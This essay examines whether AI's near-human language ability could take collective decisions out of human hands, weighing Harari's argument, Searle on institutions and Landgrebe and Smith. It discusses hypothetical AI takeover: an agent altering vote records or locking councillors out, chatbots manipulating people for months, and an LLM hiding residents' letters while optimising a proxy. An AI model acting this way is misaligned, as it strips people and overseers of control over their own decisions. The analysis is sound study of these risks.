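# Does near-human language ability let AI take collective decisions out of human hands?

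## What the claim says about language, control and collective decisions

People make most of their collective decisions through language. A parliament debates a bill and votes on a text, a court hears arguments and writes a judgment, and two governments negotiate the clauses of a treaty. In the early 2020s, computer programs began to read and write such texts about as well as people do. Some writers, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argue that this puts human control of these decisions at risk, because whoever uses words best will end up controlling what words create, such as laws and treaties. The claim belongs to a wider debate about losing control of AI. Much of that debate concerns machines that could out-plan people or resist being shut down, whereas this claim treats skill with language as the main source of danger.

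A link between talking machines and machines in charge is about as old as AI research. The mathematician Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, asked an audience to suppose that thinking machines were possible, and then drew out the consequences. The talk went out on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme from Manchester on which Turing was that week's guest. Such machines would soon outstrip human powers, the argument ran. They would not die, and they could converse with each other to sharpen their wits. The sentence that comes next opens with "At some stage therefore", and concludes that we should expect the machines to take control, in the way Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* mentions. (In the novel they never do, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes.)

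That "therefore" rests on machines improving rapidly, never dying, and talking to each other to get cleverer. The passage doesn't describe people losing arguments or votes to machines. So Turing's remark anticipates the worry about superior intelligence more than the worry about language.

### Language models and agents

A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to produce language. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with contributions from over 100 experts. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, it mostly predicts what comes next, and when it is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network. The result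 is a base model, which continues text well but is poor at conversation. Post-training refines it, for example by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. The finished model has near-human language ability if people treat what it writes much as they treat another person's words.

A model on its own takes in text and produces text, and somebody else has to act on it. An AI agent can act on its own output because developers have connected the model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and the controls of a computer, using software they call scaffolding. A user gives the agent a goal, usually in ordinary language, and the agent plans, acts, checks the result and carries on with little supervision. For example, an agent can not only draft a letter to every councillor in the county, as an LLM can, but also send the letters, read the replies and book a hall.

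Much of what people fear from "language AI" is about agents. If human control weakens once agents are in use, language ability is one possible cause, but so are planning and access to other people's accounts.

### What it takes to control a decision

A collective decision is a choice that a group makes through a shared procedure, such as a vote, a law, a court ruling or a negotiated agreement. A change in fashion isn't a collective decision, even though it affects everybody, because no procedure produced it.

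Control is harder to define. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who discuss loss of control at length don't first establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to reliably achieve them. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because wanting to win isn't a reliable way of winning.

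On this account, control requires four things. The person or group must be able to set goals and later change them. They must have a working loop of finding out what is happening, deciding, and intervening. They must have enough capacity to handle the conditions they face (a heater that can't keep a room warm in a blizzard doesn't control the room's temperature). And the parts of an organisation must work toward roughly the same goals as the whole.

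A group controls a decision to the extent that its members can reverse it and that the outcome would change if their considered aims changed. Control is therefore a matter of degree. No electorate has ever had complete control of its government, so the fair comparison is with how much control people had before the AI came.

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control of the AI rather than control of decisions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which describes humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues describe AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. People can lose either kind of control without losing the other. For example, a town might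 be able to switch off its AI but no longer set its own budget, while an agent that has copied itself across the internet and can't be recalled might not change any votes. Displacement is the loss of control over decisions because AI systems come to direct them.

### A town council replaces its clerk

An imaginary council has nine members. For twenty years its clerk has drawn up the agenda, summarised residents' letters, drafted the motions and kept the minutes. When the clerk retires, the council gives the job to an LLM.

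Many of the changes that follow could look alarming without being a loss of control. The LLM may write everything the council publishes. Councillors may approve nine in ten drafts unchanged, but they may have done the same with the old clerk's drafts, and a high approval rate is what one would expect if the drafts matched what councillors wanted. Residents may not notice that a machine answered their letters, which might be a reason for complaint but doesn't show who makes the decisions.

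Whether the town is in control depends on whether its decisions still follow what residents want. Suppose residents used to want the swimming pool closed to save money, but now want it open. If their letters reach the councillors and the vote changes, the town is in control, no matter who wrote the motion. Now suppose the LLM's summaries leave out the letters about the pool, and the councillors vote in good faith to close it. The outcome didn't change when the residents' aims did, so the town has lost control of this decision, even though nine humans voted on it.

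This could happen even if the LLM had no bias against swimming. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, worry about systems that optimise what people can measure instead of what they value. Their example is an AI system in law enforcement that makes a community seem safer by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. A council that judged its LLM by the number of unresolved complaints could get a similar result.

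How bad this is depends on the second half of the test. If an angry public meeting brings the letters to light and the council reopens the pool, the town has control back. But after five years, there might be nobody left at the council who knows the procedures, and only the LLM's software might be able to read the records. If doing without it would halt planning permissions for a year, the council would still have the legal right to cancel the contract, but it would never accept that disruption.

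Human sign-off shows little about whether people control a decision. Chin and colleagues describe how Starbucks in South Korea launched a "tank" tumbler in May 2026, on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. A generative AI tool had allegedly supplied the slogan. Seven people reportedly took part in a four-stage approval process, but some signed off without opening the attachments, and somebody added the slogan late without submitting it for approval. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Councillors with a hundred pages to read in a few days would also need extra effort to correct an AI's mistakes.

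Organisations do sometimes take back work they have handed to AI. The payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI assistant, which handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then got much worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and promised to rehire staff. Chin and colleagues count this as a loss of control. It was one in daily service, but at the level of company policy, management noticed the problem and changed course. This is why they insist on always asking who has control, and at what level. A council that no longer chooses the wording of its minutes, for example, has lost only a little control.

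### Seizing control, influencing people and taking what they hand over

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways powerful AI systems could disempower humans. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people can no longer build flourishing lives. Disenfranchisement, the form closest to losing control of collective decisions, means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement can occur without the other two. Bales imagines humans who keep a pleasant, self-governing Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy.

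Bales also distinguishes power over people from power to do things. Power over somebody, at least when it is illegitimate, comes at that person's expense. Power to do things needn't, since a researcher who cures cancer gets rich and the patients are better off too. Bales therefore rejects the argument that humans will lose power because AI will gain it and one side's gain is another's loss. The distinction matters for language because skill with words is, on the face of it, a power to do things. An LLM that writes better than anyone in town hasn't thereby taken anything from anyone. Anyone who argues that language ability displaces people has to explain how writing well leads to being in charge.

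There are three routes by which that step might happen.

One is seizure, where AI systems take control against the will of those who hold it. For example, the council's LLM, now an agent, might alter the record of a vote or lock the members out of their accounts. Bales finds that the case for radical disempowerment by this route depends on strong assumptions: that some systems will pursue goals of enormous scope, that they will be much more capable than people, and that their goals won't respect human flourishing. Some of the arguments also assume that the AI would gain more from force than from trade, which is far from obvious when the other side can retaliate. None of these assumptions is specifically about language. Bales regards the evidence as speculative and leans towards scepticism.

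Influence works differently, because people keep their votes and the AI changes what they believe or want. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) outlines how this might happen in an election, in which someone uses AI to make misleading material, voters come to hold false views they otherwise wouldn't, and the result departs from their own values. This is why the test of control refers to *considered* aims. If councillors change their minds because of an LLM's accurate warning that the pool roof is about to fall in, nobody has lost control, since good arguments are supposed to change votes. If the warning is made up, the vote no longer expresses what the councillors would want if they knew the facts.

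People can also hand over control, and Bernardi and colleagues stress that this can happen without anyone intending harm. An institution relies on an AI a little more because it looks cheaper or better than the human decision-maker. The AI's work then becomes too hard for humans to check unaided, so the institution brings in AI auditors and relies on AI for the checking too. The routes can also combine, as in Bales's case for seizure, which includes the claim that humans will first hand over substantial power voluntarily.

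Election manipulation and dependence on AI decision-makers differ in how easily people can undo the damage. A government with robust evidence of manipulation can rerun an election, and Bernardi and colleagues list Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia as countries that have held reruns. They also suggest that agencies could remove a harmful AI system from its role in an institution that has come to depend on it, much as competition authorities intervene against companies. That seems much harder if people no longer know how to do the system's work.

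The online essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that handing decisions over need not be a loss, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims could increase their effective control of events. This is right on the definition of control above. A company controls its deliveries without steering the lorries, and the town gains control by delegating if the LLM brings up letters that the old clerk used to lose. But the argument depends heavily on the AI sharing people's aims, and on somebody being able to find out when it doesn't.

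### Losing control to an AI, or to its owners

Suppose the company that supplies the council's LLM has friends in property development and quietly adjusts the model so that its briefings favour building on the pool site. The residents have then lost control to the company, not to an AI. Whittlestone and Clarke distinguish the danger that AI could concentrate power in the hands of companies and governments from the danger that humans in general could lose control of the future to AI systems. Bales likewise sets aside the case where a group of people uses AI to seize power from everyone else.

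The test of control in these cases is whether the briefings would change if the company changed its mind. If they would, the company is steering and the LLM is its instrument. If they would stay the same whatever the company, the council or the residents wanted, no person is steering, and the AI may not be steering in any sense either. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without an AI gaining it, simply because the AI disrupts things. They also cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to LLMs by late 2025. Many councils might therefore use what is in effect the same LLM, with the same blind spots, and make the same mistake in the same year without anyone having intended it.

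### Three readings of "threshold"

Writers often call near-human language ability a threshold, and this can mean at least three things.

The claim might mean that language ability is *sufficient* for AI to displace humans from collective decisions. Displacement should then follow wherever people use capable LLMs, even without planning, legal authority or dependence. A single town that gave an LLM the clerk's job for many years and stayed in control would be a counterexample. A defender could always reply that displacement hasn't happened yet, so this reading needs a time limit before it can be tested. Fluent models are already in wide use, so evidence should be appearing now.

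The claim might mean that language ability is *necessary* for AI to take collective decisions out of human hands. Systems that can't use language offer a test of this reading. Whittlestone and Clarke recall the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading algorithms caused a trillion-dollar fall in share prices over about 36 minutes. A share price isn't a collective decision, but the crash does show that people can lose control of events through speed alone. Chin and colleagues mention a more relevant case, in which AI wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands for benefit fraud. A fraud score can affect how the state treats a family without any conversation taking place. A defender might fall back on the more modest and more plausible claim that scoring systems can take over decisions in one office at a time, while only AI with language ability can do so in all of them.

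Or language ability might be a *warning mark*: risk rises sharply around the time it arrives, whatever the cause. A few counterexamples either way wouldn't refute this reading, but it does predict a jump, and checking for one means counting cases of lost control before and after, which is hard. Bengio and colleagues say that it remains difficult to assess when models become likely enough to undermine control that mandatory precautions are justified, partly because capabilities may interact in ways researchers don't yet understand. They also report an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Fluent language, planning and tool use have all improved within a few years of one another, so even a clear jump in incidents wouldn't show that language caused it.

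What the council should do depends largely on which reading is true. If language ability is sufficient, the council shouldn't give an LLM the clerk's job, since no safeguard would help for long. If language ability is only necessary, or only a warning sign, the council has to look at who checks the summaries, which accounts the LLM can open, and whether anyone in the building could still do the work by hand.

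## Harari's argument that what is made of words will pass to AI

Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Sapiens*, has long argued that humans dominate the planet because large numbers of them can believe the same story. Nations, gods and money are all such stories, told in words. When computer programs learned to write well, he concluded that they could take control of everything people had built on such stories. He has made this case since early 2023 in essays, talks and a book, and it has become the best-known argument that AI's language ability could take collective decisions out of human hands.

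### From AI storytellers to AI companies

In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) called language the operating system of human culture. The New York Times published the essay on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against the harms of social media. The three argued that people make law, money, nations and computer code out of language, so an AI that masters language has the master key to civilisation. They said it wouldn't need an army of robots, because it could surround people with illusions and tell them stories that made them shoot others if necessary. They thought that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the US presidential race.

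Harari (2023), in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at the Frontiers Forum that spring, argued that AI could threaten people without becoming conscious or learning to get around the physical world, though science fiction usually assumes it needs both. It could mass-produce political manifestos, fake news and even scriptures for new cults, and it could also become people's friend. Somebody who argues with a bot about abortion can't persuade it, but the longer they talk, the better it learns how to persuade them. Harari's example of this influence was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who lost a well-paid job for announcing in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but Harari asked what else a chatbot could get people to do if it could get somebody to risk their job.

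Harari made the same case in much the same words in *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, an essay for The Economist that April. At this stage, he proposed keeping powerful new tools from the public until somebody had shown them to be safe, and making every AI disclose that it is an AI.

In *Nexus*, a 2024 book on the history of information networks, Harari added a theory of power. In Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. Harari thinks the fable misleads because it shows one person acquiring enormous power alone, whereas human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. The book treats computers as new members of the networks in which people cooperate, unlike printing presses, which couldn't write books or decide which ones to print.

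By the time Harari spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, this idea had become central to his argument. In the transcript, Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he begins by describing AI as an agent, a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He ends by asking the politicians in the room whether their countries will recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property and sue people in court. Companies, some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India already have this status, but humans have always made decisions on their behalf, whereas an AI could make its own. In a New York Times interview that May, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump’s Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), Harari said that people really lose control at the moment they recognise AIs as legal persons, and called for a ban.

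Within weeks, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a legal category for companies that could hire, sue and donate to political campaigns without any human involvement. In *Se l’intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, the Italian version of his Financial Times article, Harari (2026) admitted that he had not imagined this would happen so soon. CNews' Russian summary of the article, *Автор бестселлера «Краткая история человечества» предсказал возникновение нечеловеческих ИИ-государств* (2026), reports that he draws a comparison with Batavia, the city that the Dutch East India Company built on the ashes of Jayakarta in 1619 and ran for its shareholders. It also reports that he now calls corporate personhood the universal key to financial, economic and political systems.

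In 2023 Harari described language as the master key. But if language were enough, an AI wouldn't need Argentina to change its company law. The 2023 argument is about AI changing what people believe, while the 2026 argument is mostly about people giving AI a legal position. The later argument is easier to defend and depends less on language. Harari hasn't dropped the earlier one, though, and he states it most boldly in the Davos speech.

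### The argument in seven steps

The statement is that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI". Harari applies it to the legal system, to books and to religion, particularly religions that give authority to a holy text. Spelled out, and aimed at collective decisions, the argument looks something like this:

1. People make and run laws, money, states and other institutions through language (the institutions premise). Harari states this.
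2. Humans came to dominate the planet because language lets strangers cooperate in large numbers (the coordination premise). Harari states this too.
3. AI systems use language as well as people do, or soon will (the parity premise). Harari states this, sometimes in a stronger form.
4. Whoever uses language best gains control over the things made of language (the transfer premise). Harari doesn't state this, and the argument fails without it.
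5. So AI systems will gain control of laws, money, states and other institutions. Harari states this.
6. People will lose whatever control the AI systems gain. Harari only hints at this.
7. People make their collective decisions through these institutions, so they will lose control of their collective decisions. Harari says this about democracy, but the general version has to be supplied.

At Davos, Harari remarked that AI puts words in order better than many of us and concluded, with only a "therefore" in between, that it will take over whatever is made of words. Turing's prediction that machines would take control also relied on a "therefore". The transfer premise would have to supply the missing step.

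Harari's premise about coordination seems to give little support to his claim that what is made of words will pass to AI. In the Noema interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, he compares a state or an army to a body, whose billions of cells can only work towards common goals by exchanging information. Humans learned to do this with words and chimpanzees didn't, and humans now decide what happens to chimpanzees. But this compares a species that has language with species that don't, so it tells us little about what happens when two parties both have language and one is somewhat better at it. The analogy also seems to require that AI systems use language to cooperate with one another against people, and it isn't obvious that they would.

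There is also a mismatch between steps 3 and 4. If AI is only as good as people, nobody is the best user of language and the transfer premise has nothing to work on. In the Frontiers talk, Harari said that AI was gaining a mastery of language beyond the *average* human's. The average human doesn't draft treaties. To get to step 5, AI has to beat the people who do, or at least be so much cheaper that it crowds them out. (How good AI is at conversation is a separate question, and the argument could fail at step 4 even if the machines are superb.)

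As for step 6, Harari told the Davos audience that something was about to take humanity's superpower away. But Bales's point that one side's gain in power needn't be the other's loss also applies to skill with words. Harari needs to explain how AI's use of language would spoil people's own use of it. The 2023 texts offer an explanation based on the view that democracy is a conversation: people can't hold a meaningful conversation about what to do if they can't tell which participants are human. That would be a real loss of control, and a disclosure rule would address it.

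Dir.bg's *Ювал Ноа Харари*, a Bulgarian news report on the speech, relays a more basic complaint about step 5 from the linguist Emily Bender. She says that talk of AI taking things over obscures what people and companies are doing when they build and use these systems. In the council example, this is the case where the supplier adjusts the LLM to favour its friends in property development. Harari allowed for this in his 2023 talk, saying that power might go to AI "oracles" or to the people and companies that control them. But an argument about who controls institutions can't leave that open. Harari does seem to care about the difference. In the headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), from a public conversation that October, he says that fascism isn't the worst case, because fascism is still human.

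### How words make a marriage

The premise about institutions has better support than Harari's metaphors. The philosopher John Searle devoted two books, *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) and *Making the Social World* (2010), to the puzzle of how a fact can be objective yet exist only because people treat it as a fact. A twenty-dollar bill, for example, is worth twenty dollars only because people treat it as worth that much, but anyone who thinks it is worth fifty is mistaken.

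Searle's formula for such facts is that X counts as Y in context C. Paper that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) counts as money (Y) in the United States (C). The paper can then do something that its physical make-up doesn't explain. A screwdriver turns screws because it is hard and the right shape, whatever people believe about it, but a banknote buys bread only as long as people collectively recognise it as money. Searle calls this kind of function a status function. People create status functions because they carry rights and duties. For example, the holder of a banknote can use it to settle a debt, and the creditor can then no longer demand payment.

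People give things a status through what Searle calls declarations, which make something true by representing it as true. For example, the chair of a meeting closes it by saying that it is closed. An ordinary statement, by contrast, is meant to describe the world, and an order is meant to get somebody to change it. Searle claims that every institutional fact, apart from language itself, comes from a declaration or from something that works the same way, such as a habit of treating one person as the leader.

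In a civil wedding in England, two people each say that they take the other as their lawful wedded husband or wife. These utterances are the X. The context C includes a registrar, two witnesses, an approved place, and the fact that neither person is already married. The Y is a married couple, with new rights over each other's property and pensions. Their words change their legal status, though no physical measurement of them would detect the change.

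The registrar's position is another status, which exists because an Act of Parliament provides for it. The Act is a text that counts as law because Parliament passed it in the right way. Parliament is several hundred people who count as a parliament because of elections and older laws. Nearly every layer of the wedding consists of something people have said or written, and all of it depends on most people in England going along with it. Searle stresses that people can recognise an institution without liking it, out of habit or even in despair.

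Some statuses don't need a physical object to attach to. When a lawyer registers a company, no object becomes the company, and Searle came to accept that the formula has to be loosened for such cases. The same is true of most money. Harari notes that more than 90% of it is just information in computers.

Harari is right that people couldn't have laws, money or marriages without language. In an example from the Davos session, a horse at a market can see one human giving another some shiny discs but can't understand that somebody has just sold it.

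### Whose words count

The wedding also shows what is wrong with the transfer premise. An English couple can get through the legally required words in under a minute, and the law supplies the wording. They can mumble it. Meanwhile the best man may give the finest speech that anyone in the room has ever heard, and at the end of it the best man is no more married than before. Two actors can say the couple's exact words on a stage every night for a year and go home single. What makes the words work is standing, the recognised position that turns somebody's words into an official act. Better wording doesn't confer standing, and a lack of eloquence doesn't remove it. (Whether people could give standing to an AI is a different matter, and the reason why Harari's turn to legal personhood is important.)

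Lawmaking works the same way. In the United Kingdom, a small office of specialist lawyers, the Parliamentary Counsel, drafts the government's bills. The drafters take instructions from departments, and Parliament can reject what they write. They are the best at the words laws are made of, and few ministers could do their job, so the transfer premise wrongly implies that they have been running the country since the Victorian era. They no doubt have some influence over the details, and an AI drafter would too, but that is far less than control of the law.

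"Take over" seems to have two meanings in Harari's sentence. AI could take over the legal system by writing most of the contracts, briefs and statutes, which is plausible and follows fairly directly from AI writing well and cheaply. Or it could take over by deciding what the law will be. The council with an LLM for a clerk shows how the first can happen without the second. Computers took over the arithmetic in government budgets decades ago, and they are far better at it than any finance minister, but budgets still reflect what ministers want to spend money on.

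Harari could fairly object that people use words, but never arithmetic, to tell others what to want. This objection changes the premise, however, because the danger would then come from proposing and persuading. An AI could be excellent at writing statutes without being much good at either.

Harari applies the argument most confidently to religion. He says that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that an AI can easily remember all the words in all the Jewish books, which no human can. An August 2026 essay in Public Discourse rejects three assumptions it finds hidden in this argument: that religion is basically made of words, that expertise means mastery of texts, and that authority goes to the expert. The essay argues that the greatest scholar never had to remember everything, only to know where to look. It adds that in Jewish tradition the oral interpretation of scripture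 matters more than the written text, so much so that the scholars' understanding of a passage outweighs what God originally meant by it.

One of the Talmud's most famous stories illustrates that expertise doesn't give a person the authority to decide for a group. Rabbi Eliezer and the other sages disagree about whether a certain oven is ritually pure. He makes every possible argument, but the others aren't convinced. He then works several miracles, and a voice from heaven announces that he is right. The sages still rule against him by majority, because the law is "not in heaven" and his vote counts no more than anyone else's.

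Still, authority can follow expertise in practice even when the rules say otherwise. If everyone in a congregation starts taking their questions to an AI because its answers are quicker and more learned, the rabbi loses influence despite keeping the title. At Davos, the moderator, neuroscientist Irene Tracey, suggested that people would go on valuing human thinkers as they value Olympic sprinters, even though cars are faster. Harari asked her whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a moving life story or an AI with no story but better advice.

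Most people would presumably follow the AI, at least with their pension. They would still control it as long as the advice changed whenever their plans did.

### A better version of the transfer premise

Searle's theory does leave Harari one good way to repair the argument. If statuses last only as long as people recognise them, and words can change what people recognise, then an AI that is persuasive enough doesn't need any standing of its own. It could persuade people to transfer their recognition from one institution to another, or just to vote a particular way. The premise would then be that whoever *persuades* best gains control over things that depend on people's agreement.

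This claim is much more believable than the original, but its truth depends on how much better AI is at persuading people, whether the people who matter are listening, and how long the effects last. Thinking about what laws are made of can't settle those questions. A reader raised the second one in the comments under economist Pierre Lemieux's Econlib reply to the Economist essay. Millions of people already produce political content every day for free, the reader wrote, and attention is scarce. The reader asked how a bot would start a conversation with someone who doesn't answer calls from unknown numbers. Another reader pointed out that "wrong number" text scammers already do this. They chat with a stranger for weeks or months before asking for money, and a chatbot could do the same with far more people at once and remember everything they said. Both readers seem to be right. Publishing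 huge numbers of AI-written articles might change very little, but chatbots that message people individually for months could seriously harm the minority who reply.

Even a very persuasive AI would have to deal with rules meant to slow persuasion down. Amending the US Constitution ordinarily requires the agreement of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, however good the case for the amendment. In the interview with Klein, Harari praises the Constitution for including a way to amend it, and describes elections as a way for people to correct their last mistake. These mechanisms are also made of words. They let a group reverse a decision, and they give it time to notice that somebody has talked it into a bad one.

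### Force, property and habit

Institutions rely on physical action as well as words. A court can order a tenant to leave, but if the tenant stays, someone has to come and change the locks. Klein opened the interview with a clip of Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, saying that the real world is governed by strength, force and power. If he is right, an AI that can only use words is in a weak position.

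Harari argues that brute force could never have got humans beyond small bands of hunter-gatherers. At Davos, he said that engineers can make weapons and soldiers can use them, but to build an army you have to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate, and you do that with religion or ideology. Searle similarly argues that the police and the army can't be the foundation of all status functions, because they consist of status functions themselves.

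This is a good answer to Miller but a weaker defence of the transfer premise. It shows that words are necessary for raising an army, but Harari needs to show that better words could take the army away from its general. Soldiers obey because of rank, pay, months of drill and what happens to deserters. A speech occasionally overcomes all that. In Petrograd in 1917, troops ordered to fire on the crowds joined them instead, but this was after years of a disastrous war and during a food shortage. Harari also concedes part of Miller's point. Asked about Israel, he says that a country has to rely on force to some extent, and that it is better off with both a strong army and a peace agreement than with only one of them.

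Words alone are not enough to keep control of property either. In the Frontiers talk, Harari named Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff as people who created little of value but were extremely capable storytellers. They are good evidence that a story can move billions of dollars and that rich, experienced investors will fall for one. Madoff kept his fraud going for decades, but it collapsed in 2008, when clients asked for some $7 billion back and he didn't have it. Bankman-Fried's exchange failed in much the same way, and all three went to prison. An AI that talked its way into control of other people's money could do enormous harm before anyone stopped it, but to keep that control it would have to be able to return the money when everyone wanted to withdraw.

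Habit also protects institutions from persuasion. People accept banknotes mostly because they accepted them yesterday and expect the shop to accept them tomorrow. If a brilliant essay convinced one shopkeeper to refuse pounds, he would only lose some customers, because everyone else would still be relying on each other to accept them. A persuader would have to change many minds at about the same time. But if an AI became part of the routine, habit would protect the AI in the same way.

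Several of Harari's own examples of lost control have little to do with skill in language. At Davos, Harari told the story, which he calls part myth and part history, of Vortigern, king of the Britons, who brought in Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries saw that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it. The story is a good warning about hiring agents with minds of their own, but the Anglo-Saxons won with weapons. The 2023 essay calls social media humanity's first contact with AI, and says that humanity lost. That AI chose which human posts to show people, according to what kept them engaged, and wrote nothing itself. If it did as much damage as Harari thinks, then near-human language ability isn't necessary for that kind of damage.

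Finance is the example Harari uses most often in 2026. He predicts that AIs will invent financial devices no human can understand, and that presidents and central bankers will grasp them no better than a horse at the market grasps money. The precedent is the collateralised debt obligation, a bundle of loans designed by a few clever mathematicians, which almost no politician understood and which helped to cause the crash of 2008. People lost control in that case because of complexity, which Harari describes as mathematical. Klein objected that nobody fully understands the markets we already live with. Harari agreed, but said that until now some human had to understand enough to make each decision, which limited the complexity, and that AI removes this requirement. This may be the most worrying part of his case, but it does not depend on how well AIs use language.

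At Davos, Harari expressed doubts about the power of words in general, asking, "Are we at the end of the road for words?" He said people go there because they think they can change the world by talking, and as an author and lecturer he would like this to be true. But engineers and soldiers, he said, change things by acting.

Harari could mean that human words will soon stop mattering because machines will produce better ones. That reading fits the rest of the speech and doesn't affect his argument. But he asks whether words have stopped working, and contrasts them with action, which suggests that words in general might be losing their influence on events. If so, AI is about to master something that no longer has much effect, and his audience should have worried more about who was building drones.

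## The Turing test and the argument that machines cannot master dialogue

Harari's argument depends on AI using language as well as people do. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, think it never will. They agree with Harari about the importance of language, and call conversation the foundation of human society and culture. But this doesn't worry them, because they think a machine would have to master dialogue before it could rule anybody, and that mathematics makes such mastery impossible.

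Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, give the argument in four steps:

1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue.
2. A computer can only run programs that implement such models, so no program can behave as people do in dialogue.
3. Anything with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning intelligence as broad as a person's, would have to be able to do this.
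4. So there can be no AGI.

They support the third step with examples of jobs a general machine might do. A robot that carries goods has to understand a shouted warning, and a program that processes insurance claims has to understand the letters. On this view, AI could take over very little without language ability.

The argument grew into a book. *In Our Own Image* (2024) notes that the book came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It applies the first step to the whole human brain and adds that if AGI is impossible, machines will never rule the world. Landgrebe and Smith left the core argument unchanged in the second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), which includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language.

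### Why a conversation is supposed to defeat mathematics

Suppose that in round 7 of a conversation, Mary says something to Jack that makes sense only in light of round 3, and it reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about. His reply is coherent to him but surprises her. Landgrebe and Smith call such a reply erratic because nobody could compute it from the remark before it.

They then go through the mathematical tools for describing change over time. Differential equations can describe how heat spreads from a source, but only because few variables matter, and a conversation has far too many. A Markov model assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, so it would not take round 3 into account. Brownian motion, which economists use for share prices, assumes that each change is independent of the past, that the statistics stay the same over time, and that the changes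 follow a bell curve, none of which is true of conversations.

According to the paper, machine learning doesn't help because conversations vary as much as human culture does, and nobody could collect enough of them to train on. People also leave much of what they mean unsaid, so even a complete transcript would lack it. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "They caught a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died." The grammar doesn't show whether a fish or an angler died, so the reader has to work it out.

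The complaint about Markov models doesn't apply to LLMs in the way the argument needs. An LLM estimates a probability for each possible next word given the words so far:

P(next word | all the words so far)

In a conversation of ordinary length, "all the words so far" goes back to the start, so in round 7 it still includes round 3. It doesn't include Jack's private memories, but Mary can't access those either, and she can still talk to him. A machine in Jack's place would have no past to be reminded of, but it could make one up without Mary being able to tell.

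The point about data is better, but it would also imply that children can't learn to talk. After a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them, and no child hears more than a tiny fraction either. A learner's success depends on how well it generalises from the examples it gets, which we can't determine by counting possible conversations. Current chatbots routinely handle sentences like the one about the fish.

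### "Cannot" and "cannot yet"

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, made the most thorough reply. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that "we cannot model complex systems" might mean either that nobody currently knows how or that no method could exist. The book needs the stronger claim and explicitly makes it, comparing it to Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Rapaport finds no similar proof in the book, only a survey of known methods that fall short and an appeal to the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that better ones would come. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus.

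He also asks why a machine would need such an exact model. People misjudge emergencies and miss puns, and they still count as intelligent. A balloonist can fly without tracking every atom of the gas. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

The two authors deny that they ever asked for perfection. They say that nobody can model, even approximately, how a foraging parrot copes with a situation it has never met, so engineers have nothing to build from. This is a strong answer only if engineers must understand an ability before they can produce it. Nobody wrote down the rules by which an LLM works out who died at the stream. The ability came from a training procedure that its developers set up.

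The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) makes a related point about hurricanes in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. No model can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but modellers can simulate hurricanes that behave as hurricanes generally do. Uploading a person's mind might require the first kind of accuracy, but building an intelligent machine would require only the second. Similarly, an LLM in a conversation only has to produce something that a person in Jack's place might say, and doesn't have to predict what Jack himself will say.

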